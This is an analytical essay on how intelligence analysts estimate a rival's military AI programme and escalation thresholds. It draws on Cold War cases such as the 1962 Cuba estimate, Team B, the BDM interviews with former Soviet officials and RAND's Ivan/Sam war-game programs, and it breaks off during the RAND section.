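# Modelling a rival's military AI programme and its escalation behaviour

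## What analysts estimate about a rival's military AI, and what mirror-imaging is

Modelling a rival's military AI programme is a branch of intelligence analysis. Analysts try to work out what another country's armed forces are building with AI, how those forces plan to fight with it, how much they will let it decide, and what would lead them to escalate in a crisis. The work continues from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow estimated each other's missiles and bombers, and it is prone to the same error. When analysts lack evidence about the other side, they tend to assume that it thinks as they do, which is usually called mirror-imaging, or projection. In 1976 a panel of outside experts, Team B, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging in its analysis of Soviet strategy.

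The main rivals today are the United States and China. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the word "intelligentization" for the stage of modernisation in which AI becomes part of operations and command. Xi Jinping used the word three times at the Communist Party congress in October 2022, according to NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University; the concept had not come up at the 2017 congress. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) write that the Pentagon has used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis in Iran, and that it is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, with nuclear uses a lower priority.

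### What there is to estimate

Intelligence services have traditionally asked about an adversary's capabilities and intentions, and the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of analytic methods, still frames the problem that way. For military AI, it helps to split intentions into three parts, because an analyst can be right about one and badly wrong about another. Together with capabilities, this gives the analyst four things to estimate.

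One estimate concerns what the rival has: models, chips, data, sensors, and people who can run them. The people are easy to overlook, but researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that service members' limited technical literacy constrained Chinese engineers, as did limits on data and computing power. A prototype that works in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the system will work in a brigade.

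Analysts also estimate how a rival intends to use its military AI. For this they look for doctrine, meaning a military's authoritative ideas about how it will fight, as distinct from what individual officers write. China's military, the PLA, has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately keeps its definitions vague, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Commentary is much easier to find. The research institute RAND (2026) analysed more than 100 articles that 16 journals with PLA ties published between January 2024 and July 2025. Such articles are good evidence of what Chinese officers are debating, but weaker evidence of what the PLA has decided. The Chinese military "is not a hive mind", as an article in the defence outlet War on the Rocks puts it, and analysts have to distinguish the leadership's guidance from the debate below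 it.

Delegation means leaving a decision to a machine or a lower commander, in advance or in the moment. It is part of a system's design logic, which is the set of reasons behind how a military builds it, including its purpose, what it may decide, who can stop it, and what it does when communications fail. Very little of this is visible from outside. Two drones can look identical while one waits for an operator's order and the other attacks without one, and the difference may be a software setting. Public promises of "human control" help less than they might because each country understands the phrase differently, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

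Finally, analysts estimate a rival's escalation threshold, the conditions under which it would move to a more severe kind of action. Giving a range, such as a 20 to 40 per cent chance of an attack on satellites within a week of our doing X, is more honest than writing that the rival "will strike if we do X", because nobody can predict this so precisely.

Analysts may know what a rival's military AI does without knowing how it would affect the rival's decisions. For example, researchers at Chinese universities are building military tools on language models (AI systems that learn from text and respond to prompts in text) from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), the tools take in satellite imagery, intercepted signals, human reporting and public material, and produce finished assessments, recommendations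 and early warnings for commanders. An analyst who knows this still doesn't know whether commanders trust the warnings, whether a warning automatically triggers any action, or how a false one would affect a decision to fire.

### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human orders. One example is a drone that circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it.

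A decision support system gathers information, assesses a situation or proposes actions while a person formally decides. For example, in Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, computer vision software picks out objects in imagery and people decide what to do about them.

AI can also be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. For example, AI software could sift satellite data for signs of a missile launch. Su and colleagues find that discussion centres on strategic warning, targeting and decision support. But Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Scharre and Depp do report American work on AI for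 NC3 cybersecurity, though that is very different from using AI to advise a president.

These categories overlap. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries less about a machine with launch authority than about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional systems, which could shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis without their knowing it. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and many non-nuclear networks feed into them or could. The meaning of NC3 also differs between countries. Su and colleagues write that in China it refers primarily to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. An American who asks whether China has put AI into its NC3 may be assuming the American definition before looking at any evidence.

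### Mirror-imaging

The best-known account of mirror-imaging is in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. A typical sign is the phrase "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1998, India's new government tested nuclear weapons, although American experts had expected fear of US sanctions to deter it. In 1977, many in the intelligence community, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed evidence of an apparent South African nuclear test site on the grounds that the country had no enemy on whom it could effectively use a bomb.

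Even well-informed analysts can mirror-image. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst and teacher, argued in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) that veteran analysts have good reason to resent the charge, because they read foreign leaders' speeches and biographies and debrief people who have met the leaders. But some gap always remains in what they know, and the wish for a coherent story leads them to fill it with what they think would make sense to the foreign leader.

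The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 is Davis's clearest case. CIA analysts could see Egypt and Syria mobilising, but not what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted from a war. They reasoned that shrewd authoritarian rulers do not start wars they know they will lose badly, and that Egypt first needed several years to rebuild the air force Israel had all but destroyed in 1967. They concluded that the mobilisation must be an exercise or a defensive precaution. In fact, Sadat believed he would lose power unless he risked a war to restart negotiations over Sinai, and he planned to counter Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles. His government had also encouraged the belief that Egypt would rebuild its air force before fighting, which shows that a rival who knows an analyst's assumptions can exploit them.

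Mirror-imaging takes the same form with AI. Suppose an analyst learns that the PLA has bought software that ranks targets, but finds no evidence of who approves the rankings. An officer would approve them in the analyst's own service, so the analyst writes that an officer does so in the PLA. That may well be true, but the analyst has no evidence about China to support it. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have no alternative to this kind of guess, but says they should then hold it with little confidence. I would add that readers can't discount the guess if the analyst presents it as a finding.

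### Empathy, and the opposite error

Like mirror-imaging, strategic empathy involves putting oneself in the rival's place. But the analyst tries to reason from the rival's own situation, beliefs and fears instead of assuming that the rival shares the home side's beliefs. *Primer on Strategic Empathy and US Foreign Policy* (Shore, 2026) describes it as discerning an enemy's drivers and constraints, meaning why the enemy wants something and what holds it back. *Strategic Empathy* (Bidgood, Carlin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to how adversaries acquire, threaten to use and use strategic weapons.

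The psychologist Abbe (2023), in *Understanding the Adversary*, prefers the term "perspective taking" because an analyst can follow an adversary's thinking without sharing the adversary's emotions or wanting to help. Abbe explains that this is hard because people default to their own view. Leaving that view takes effort, and the effort is wasted without background knowledge of the other party. Psychologists mostly measure the skill with self-report questionnaires, which capture motivation better than accuracy, so an analyst who feels empathetic has little assurance of being right.

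Analysts can also ask what a rival values and still answer partly from their own point of view. In the early 1980s American strategists argued that deterrence should threaten what Soviet leaders themselves valued, including the Communist Party and the security forces that kept it in power. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, agreed with the principle but doubted that the strategists had applied it correctly. If Soviet leaders believed their own statements that the people supported the regime, they might expect the party to recover after a war. The strategists had relied partly on an American view of Soviet rule.

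People wary of mirror-imaging can overcorrect and treat the rival as alien or uniformly aggressive. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. When a rival does something unwelcome, they attribute it to the rival's motives and overlook the possibility that the rival is reacting to them. A little projection would help here, because officials who know how much muddle and bargaining lies behind their own policies still see a coherent plan behind everyone else's. Jervis did not conclude that states should always correct for excess suspicion, since mistaking an enemy for a friend may do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

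Shore uses two fables to distinguish a rival that is aggressive by nature, like the scorpion, from one that is reacting to its circumstances, like a lion that may be roaring because of a thorn in its paw. The extreme form of mistaking the second for the first is the "inherent bad faith" model, which the political psychologist Ole Holsti described in a study of the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles. Someone who holds this model presumes the rival is implacably hostile and dismisses any conciliatory move as propaganda or weakness, so no evidence can count against it.

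Analysts cannot safely assume in advance that China's approach to military AI will resemble the American one, or that it will differ. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, expects the PLA's approach to differ from American efforts, partly because of its strategic culture and organisation. But NDU Press notes a parallel between the PLA's high hopes for AI and those of Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2017 that AI might change the nature of warfare. An analyst who sees a resemblance between the two militaries is therefore not necessarily mirror-imaging.

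### Why AI makes the problem harder

Analysts can count missile silos and bombers in satellite photographs. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but not the models running inside it, and a military can copy a model onto a thousand machines without moving any equipment. The evidence therefore has larger gaps than it did for missiles, which leaves analysts more room to fill them by assuming the rival does what their own side does.

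An AI system's uses are also harder to infer from the system itself. A ballistic missile has a fairly narrow range of purposes, but the same language model might summarise supply reports, draft intelligence assessments or suggest targets. Jervis warned that people overlook how often evidence that fits their theory also fits another. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway and concluded that they were breaking out into the Atlantic, as both countries expected. The ships' early course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which is what followed. Purchases of general-purpose AI are similarly consistent with more than one military use.

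A system may also do something its builders never intended. Shanahan warns of emergent behaviour, meaning unpredictable outcomes that nobody programmed and that arise when components interact. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* adds the more ordinary risk that a machine follows the right rules in the wrong situation. In either case, what a rival's system did becomes an unreliable guide to what the rival wanted, and people are prone to see intention where there is none. The article also cites research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of an error by an AI-directed system than of a human one, because they want to punish the rival for delegating a lethal decision.

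### Escalation and nuclear forces

The traditional picture of escalation is a ladder, with each rung marking a new threshold. HCSS's *Back to the Brink* adds sideways moves into other places, times and domains, so a naval clash that spreads to satellites has escalated even if nobody has fired a heavier weapon.

Analysts also distinguish escalation by its cause. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which drew on expert exercises that included a US-China conflict over Taiwan, treats three mechanisms:

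- **Deliberate escalation:** a government knowingly takes a step up, for instance by sinking a ship to force the other side to back down.
- **Accidental escalation:** the triggering event is one that no leader chose, such as a drone mistaking a fishing boat for a warship and firing.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory.

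Mirror-imaging leads most directly to inadvertent escalation, because the government judges its act by how the act looks at home. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a malfunction alone starts a war. It is a weaker reason to doubt inadvertent escalation as defined here, where leaders authorise the act but misjudge how the rival will interpret it.

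Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. It depends largely on forces that are hard to find, especially submarines and mobile launchers. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons on evidence that an attack is under way, before it lands, which can leave leaders only minutes to decide. The danger is a false alarm like the one in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system malfunctioned and indicated an incoming American missile attack.

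If AI let one side reliably track its rival's submarines and launchers, Shanahan argues, the rival would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. Su and colleagues see a similar fear pushing states towards launch on warning. Both risks depend on the rival's confidence in its own forces. An American analyst may calculate that plenty of Chinese missiles would survive an attack and conclude that Beijing has no reason to hurry, but Beijing will act on its own calculation. CSET's researchers found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI.

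Projection can enter at every step of the work:

| Step | Form that projection takes |
| --- | --- |
| Estimating what the rival has | Assuming that the rival's forces can use a system as well as one's own could |
| Inferring doctrine | Reading a vague foreign term as the nearest concept at home |
| Inferring delegation | Placing human approval where one's own military would place it |
| Estimating how one's own programme looks | Taking for granted that the rival sees its purpose as defensive |
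| Estimating escalation thresholds | Setting the rival's threshold where one's own leaders would set theirs |
| Simulating the rival | Having a player or a language model give home-side reasoning under a foreign name |
| Checking the assessment | Passing an assumption because the reviewers share it |

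## Cold War estimates of Soviet intentions and what later evidence showed

American estimates of the Soviet Union are the best-documented test of mirror-imaging, because historians can now compare many of them with Soviet evidence. The United States government has declassified the estimates, former Soviet officials gave long interviews around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and an American archive holds the papers of a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. Nobody can yet check estimates of Chinese or Russian military AI in this way.

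### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was rapidly increasing its arms shipments to Cuba, and officials in Washington wanted to know whether nuclear missiles would follow. US intelligence agencies judged in a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 19 September, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would involve much greater risks than Moscow had accepted before. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

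Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate, defended it in a secret article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that his analysts had not ignored direct evidence of missiles, because they had none. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reports from human observers and found eight that seemed related to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them at most should have given anyone pause, and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.

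Others doubted this account. John McCone, the CIA's director, who had been predicting missiles since August, put a question mark beside the words "no valid reports" in a draft post-mortem. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published the draft. After the CIA released more files, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Misjudged Cuba Buildup, Memos Say* (1992) that analysts had discounted growing evidence because they were so sure Moscow would not take the risk.

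Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed they knew how furious Americans were about Castro and would see that putting missiles in Cuba was too dangerous. Kent described the general model behind such reasoning, in which a foreign leader is sane, has to discuss big decisions with advisers, knows the country's interests and traditional policies, and is well informed. When all of that holds, Kent argued, the leader has few enough options for an analyst to predict the choice with some confidence. The estimate failed because the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, and Kent took this as a sign that the analysts had at least judged the American reaction correctly, while Moscow had not.

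In *The Perils of Analysis*, published in the CIA's own journal four decades later, Smith (2007) replied that the analysts had imagined the Soviet leader as a Russian-speaking Western rational actor who understood American public opinion. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone had tested that last assumption. Drawing on later historical work, Smith also argued that Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba, as the estimate had said, but calculated that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were operational. The analysts had correctly identified his fear of an invasion but thought it would keep the missiles out of Cuba, when it was his main reason for sending them.

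Kent's explanation after the event seems to have been wrong too. He speculated that Soviet leaders had seen American resolve weakening after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, the Berlin Wall and setbacks in Laos. According to Smith, who cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Khrushchev regarded the United States as aggressive, not weak.

The precedent was also weaker than the estimate implied. The Soviet Union had secretly stationed medium-range nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959, according to *Operation Fürstenberg*, an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel. That deployment shows that Moscow was willing to put such weapons on foreign soil, though doing so in East Germany, which was full of Soviet troops, was much less risky than in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida.

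Kent reasonably argues that an unlikely event can happen without the forecaster having reasoned badly, and Smith concedes that checking the assumption might not have changed the conclusion. Kent's appeal to Khrushchev's mistake is weaker, because the analysts had to estimate what Khrushchev would do, which depended on how risky the plan looked from Moscow. By 1964 the CIA was studying why Soviet leaders had thought the risk was low. Kent also wondered whether the Soviet ambassador had reported the American mood and whether the Kremlin had ignored the reports because they did not come from spies, which would have been useful questions in September 1962.

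### Team B and the charge of mirror-imaging

By the mid-1970s, US intelligence agencies had both overestimated and underestimated Soviet nuclear forces. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, they estimated that it might have up to 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union built 1,371. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, gives these figures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

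Garthoff traces the later error to an assumption that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred well-protected ones would do. The analysts might have done better by looking harder at their own country, which also wanted mainly to deter but had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. They assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American theory of deterrence, but did not expect them to build far more missiles than the theory required, as the United States was doing.

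As Soviet forces grew, some of the outside advisers on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board complained that the official estimates were complacent. They proposed that outsiders more sceptical of Soviet aims write a rival estimate using the same secret data. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel on Soviet objectives and chose its members, while two smaller panels studied missile accuracy and air defences.

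According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel was instructed to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the official estimates suggested. Nobody commissioned a panel to argue that Soviet aims were less ambitious or threatening than estimated.

Team B called mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest cause of error in the estimates. It argued that analysts relied too much on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sensors, and interpreted it through American concepts because they neglected Soviet doctrine, history and politics. Most Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, which left nuclear weapons with no rational use except to deter, and the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. According to Team B, Soviet thinkers did not separate deterring a war from preparing to fight one,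 and believed that the side best prepared to come out ahead in a war was also best able to deter it.

The general charge that official analysts projected American priorities onto the Soviet Union was sound. Garthoff, a harsh critic of Team B, agrees with it and gives an example that he says the analysts' critics missed. For years the analysts underestimated the Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia. In early 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the force eventually reached 709. In 1963 they admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging behind. American planners considered these forces peripheral because they could not hit the United States, but Soviet planners saw them as covering the places where NATO's nuclear forces were closest to Soviet territory.

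Team B concluded that Soviet leaders put offence before defence in their thinking, wanted superiority in every branch of the military, and seemed to have decided that a nuclear war could be fought and won. It thought they might even believe the ability to win one was within reach. It warned of a possible short-term threat peaking between about 1980 and 1983, and saw no evidence that they were ready to cut military spending to raise living standards.

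Some of Team B's reasoning was poor even by the standards of 1976. When the panel found no intelligence on a Soviet programme to detect submarines without sonar, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous. This is close to the "inherent bad faith" model, in which no evidence can count in the rival's favour. The panel also wrote that the Soviet build-up exceeded what mutual deterrence required. Garthoff points out that the United States, which said it wanted only to deter, had built even larger strategic forces.

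Later evidence contradicted many of Team B's specific claims. Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending when Team B described a relentless build-up, and they did not speed it up again for nine years. The mobile missile defence system that Team B predicted never appeared. By 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was pressing for radical disarmament.

### Jack Snyder and strategic culture

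In a 1977 RAND report, *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, the political scientist Jack Snyder asked whether Soviet leaders in a crisis would recognise restraint in an American nuclear strike and respond in kind. Under James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, the Pentagon had begun planning limited nuclear options, which were strikes on a few selected targets. These were meant to show resolve while leaving Moscow with a great deal still to lose and therefore a reason to stop, which would work only if Soviet leaders reciprocated.

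Snyder worked from Soviet military writings, public statements and the history of Soviet military institutions, but had no Soviet war plans. Many American strategists relied on game theory, in which any rational player facing the same choices and payoffs should reach the same answer. Snyder objected that real strategists on both sides learn strategy in particular institutions, where they pick up ways of thinking that can outlast the circumstances that produced them. Snyder called this shared set of ideas, emotional responses and habits a "strategic culture".

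Snyder argued that Soviet strategic culture favoured limiting damage unilaterally, by destroying the enemy's forces and defending the homeland, and left much less room for tacit bargains about which targets to spare. American planners therefore could not count on Soviet leaders to follow American rules. But Snyder did not think culture alone determined how those leaders would act, because they might find restraint more attractive than their doctrine allowed once they actually faced a nuclear exchange.

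The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* describes a group at RAND in the late 1960s, including Schlesinger, that had stopped treating the Soviet Union as a single player who countered each American move and instead studied budgets and bureaucracies. Graham Allison, then a doctoral student, attributed the early Soviet shortage of long-range missiles to the power of the army's ground forces, which controlled the missiles until 1960 and had little interest in striking another continent. The article also stresses that memories of the German invasion of 1941 made Soviet officials worry about an attack from Central Europe, while Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor.

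Analysts can use a rival's strategic culture to fill gaps in the evidence, rather than assuming the rival reasons as their own side does. The argument becomes circular if they infer the culture from the rival's behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour. Snyder later warned against using culture to explain choices that a country's situation would explain just as well.

### What former Soviet officials told their interviewers

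Better evidence on Snyder's question came when Soviet officers became free to talk. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, directed by Andrew Marshall, hired the contractor BDM to interview them, and BDM completed its study in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study with a summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. The interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff's chief on doctrine; and Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department. BDM also interviewed missile engineers, an analyst who had built mathematical models of nuclear war, and American officials, including the former defense secretaries Schlesinger and Harold Brown.

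The interviews mostly support Snyder. Soviet doctrine called for a massive response to any nuclear use. Officers had considered proportionate responses to a limited American strike, but doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. Schlesinger told BDM that this doubt helped the United States, because the threat of a limited strike would deter Soviet leaders who expected it to end in all-out war. That may be true before a war starts, but once the first weapons had been fired, the same belief would have given Moscow less reason to hold back.

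BDM concluded that American analysts had overstated Soviet aggressiveness and understated how far Soviet leaders were deterred. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The General Staff concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. During a command exercise in 1972, officers briefed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. One general remembered that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and checked with the defence minister that this was definitely an exercise.

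BDM also found that American officials had come to play down the chance of pre-emption, meaning a Soviet strike launched because an American one seemed imminent. The interviews therefore do not show that the official estimates were simply too alarmist. Soviet commanders kept the pre-emptive option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. American war plans also contained one. An American president who thought Soviet pre-emption unlikely might have raised the alert level of US forces in a crisis to look firm, and so given Moscow the sign of attack it was watching for.

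Soviet officials also misjudged the United States. Nearly all the interviewees said they had believed it was preparing a first strike. They based this partly on satellite photographs showing American missile silos close together and fairly thinly protected. The Soviet high command reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant to fire first, though American planners did not see their force that way.

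BDM's third main finding was that the defence industry drove the growth in Soviet missile numbers more than the high command did. Brezhnev was seriously ill from the mid-1970s, and the bodies that were supposed to decide on weapons mostly approved what the industry's chiefs wanted. Design bureaus produced several missiles for the same mission, and officials resisted cuts because factories would lose jobs. American analysts inferred an aggressive plan from the resulting numbers. Marshall, who had sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had mattered so much.

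The officials interviewed were recalling events from up to 25 years earlier and had reasons to present themselves as defensive and sensible. They also contradicted one another on basic facts, such as whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed the automatic trigger for Perimeter, its system for retaliating if its leaders were dead. The interviews are still useful because documents seldom record why anyone made a decision, and the people who were there can at least try to explain it.

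### Pipes's defence and the Soviet archives

Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, defended the panel before most of this evidence was available. A Senate committee had concluded in 1978 that Team B made some valid criticisms but was too one-sided in its membership. Pipes replied that the critics had attacked the panel's motives and procedures without asking whether its main finding was correct. Senator Malcolm Wallop had made the same complaint, noting that the committee did not try to judge whose estimates were right. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the one-sidedness, arguing that if the aim was to learn why earlier estimates had misled, it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. The introduction to a 2025 reprint of extracts from Team B's report still defends the panel, and argues that the faults the panel identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

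Pipes was right that a claim should be judged on the evidence, whatever its author's motives. The best evidence on Soviet missiles is in Kataev's papers, now at Stanford University. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares them with the American estimates of the time. Americans in the late 1970s feared that new Soviet ICBMs, each carrying several warheads, would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs in their silos. Whether they could depended mainly on their accuracy, which analysts measure by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads land. As a rule of thumb, the threat to a hardened silo varies with the inverse square of the CEP, so a missile with a CEP of 700 metres is only about a third as dangerous as an otherwise identical one with a CEP of 400 metres.

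The missile figures in this table are Podvig's and the bomber figures are Garthoff's.

| Subject | American estimate | Soviet record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CEP of the first Soviet ICBMs with independently aimed warheads | About 470 metres, revised to about 400 after Team B | 650 to 700 metres |
| CEP of the improved versions deployed from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Blast pressure that Soviet silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch, or far more | At most 1,500 |
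| ICBM warheads in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | Plans for 6,200 to 6,500 |
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 (Team B) | 235 |

Official analysts had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles, and their estimates got worse after Team B. Podvig calculates that in 1991 Soviet ICBMs were barely as capable of destroying American silos as US intelligence had judged them to be ten years earlier.

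Pipes could answer that Team B was assessing intentions, and that inaccurate missiles show what Soviet engineers achieved rather than what Soviet leaders wanted. Podvig addresses this objection by looking at Soviet priorities. Around 1970, Soviet officials argued over whether to keep vulnerable missiles, useful mainly for striking first, or pay for a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose the survivable force, then worked on silos, radiation-resistant electronics, mobile launchers and early warning. The new missiles of the late 1970s and early 1980s never received guided warheads, which would have made them far more accurate. A government planning to disarm the United States in a first strike would probably have made those warheads a priority.

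Podvig's documents and the BDM interviews are not fully independent, since Kataev is a source for both. But the documents are technical papers that officials used at the time, which are much harder to distort than memories. They support the same conclusion about industry, that the build-up owed more to institutional inertia than to a strategic plan.

Team B was right about some things. Podvig says that Soviet programmes were not benign and that Moscow may have sought military or political advantage. Danilevich told BDM that the Soviet Union "strove to achieve superiority", which The Strategy Bridge quotes as evidence that Moscow rejected the American idea of a stable nuclear stalemate. The panel had also written that Soviet leaders would be ready to strike first if war appeared imminent, which fits what BDM learned about pre-emption before 1980. But wanting more missiles than the enemy is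 different from believing that one could win a nuclear war with them. The interviewees attributed the drive for superiority largely to fear of falling behind a United States that was trying to keep its lead.

### Why a correct charge did not make Team B right

Team B showed that the official analysts had little evidence that Soviet leaders shared the American view of nuclear war. That was a good reason to be less confident in the official conclusion, but it was not evidence for any particular alternative. To show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war, the panel needed evidence of what they believed, but it relied on published doctrine and the number of weapons. BDM's interviewees said that nobody in the leadership believed the official Soviet line that the country could survive such a war, and factories and design bureaus had a good deal of influence on the number of weapons.

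Pipes wrote that in the years after Team B, CIA analysts stopped mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. According to Podvig, the official estimates by 1978 described Moscow as aiming to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". If Pipes is right about the change, the analysts replaced one unsupported assumption with a worse one.

The panel also assumed that Soviet weapons programmes served a single design, and it criticised the official analysts for studying each programme separately and missing the combined effect. Jervis had described this tendency to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are in 1968. Later evidence fits neither team's description of the Soviet leaders. They wanted numerical superiority and were prepared to pre-empt, but they also feared nuclear war and were convinced that the Americans might start one.

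The same mistake would be easy to make about the hypothetical PLA target-ranking software. A reviewer could rightly object that the analyst has no evidence that an officer approves the rankings, but that would not show that the software attacks without approval.

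## Cold War machines that modelled the enemy or stood in for leaders

In the last decade or so of the Cold War, both sides wrote programs to do work that analysts and leaders had previously done. RAND built computer models that played the Soviet and American leaders in simulated wars. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, ran a model to warn when the United States might be tempted to attack. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leaders in Moscow were dead. The builders had to write down in advance how leaders would behave or what an attack would look like, so their designs are unusually good evidence of what they assumed.

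### RAND's Ivans and Sams

American war games normally had a Blue team playing the US leadership and a Red team playing the Soviet one. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) reports that few specialists were available to play Red, and that human teams varied so much that it was hard to rerun a game and see what difference one change made. RAND set out to replace any or all of the teams with programs, and demonstrated a primitive version in January 1981. Much of the later funding came from the Office of Net Assessment, which also commissioned the BDM interviews.

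In the full simulation, a Red Agent and a Blue Agent made decisions for the two alliances, a Green Agent did so for other countries, and a Force Agent worked out the results of battles. At the top of both the Red and Blue Agents, a program of about 4,000 lines stood in for the national leader. RAND called each version of the Soviet leader an "Ivan" and each version of the American one a "Sam".

The leader program left the war to simulated generals until something happened that the current war plan did not allow for, such as an escalation by the enemy. It then went through these steps:

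1. It summed up the war under three headings: status (how things were going), prospects (how they would probably go under the current plan) and risks (how badly they might go, including the chance that the enemy would escalate).
2. It updated its assumptions about the enemy, other countries and how combat worked.
3. It chose how far to escalate, then what to aim for in each region and how to pursue it. These choices picked out one of the war plans that analysts had written beforehand.
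4. It tested the plan by running the simulation forward, using its own assumptions about the enemy, which could be wrong.
5. If the plan failed the test, it tried the next one on a ranked list. If they all failed, it alerted a human operator.

Analysts wrote the judgements as if-then rules. One Ivan had rules for a war in which both sides were using battlefield nuclear weapons freely in Europe. The program counted the main war as having met its goals only if Soviet troops had gained the ground they wanted and the ratio of nuclear forces in Europe was at least two to one in Moscow's favour. If the ratio fell to 0.65, it recorded serious losses, however well the troops were doing. Davis and colleagues thought that real leaders seldom took a weighted average of the two factors, as a conventional analyst might have.

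The builders handled escalation by listing 17 situations, from Soviet preparations to invade Iran to intercontinental nuclear war. For each Ivan or Sam, an analyst filled in a grid of the moves that leader was likely to consider, whether escalating or de-escalating, and then wrote rules for them. For example, if someone had already fired a few nuclear weapons in Europe as a demonstration, one Ivan would end the war if he had met his goals. If he was only making progress, with good prospects and low risks, he would first test plans that went no further than demonstrative strikes, and would consider general use of battlefield nuclear weapons only if those plans failed. An Ivan who had invaded Iran and run into American troops might look for a quick conventional victory and, if no plan produced one, stop with part of what he wanted. The builders knew that some combinations, such as a nuclear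 war at sea and a conventional one on land, didn't fit naturally into their list.

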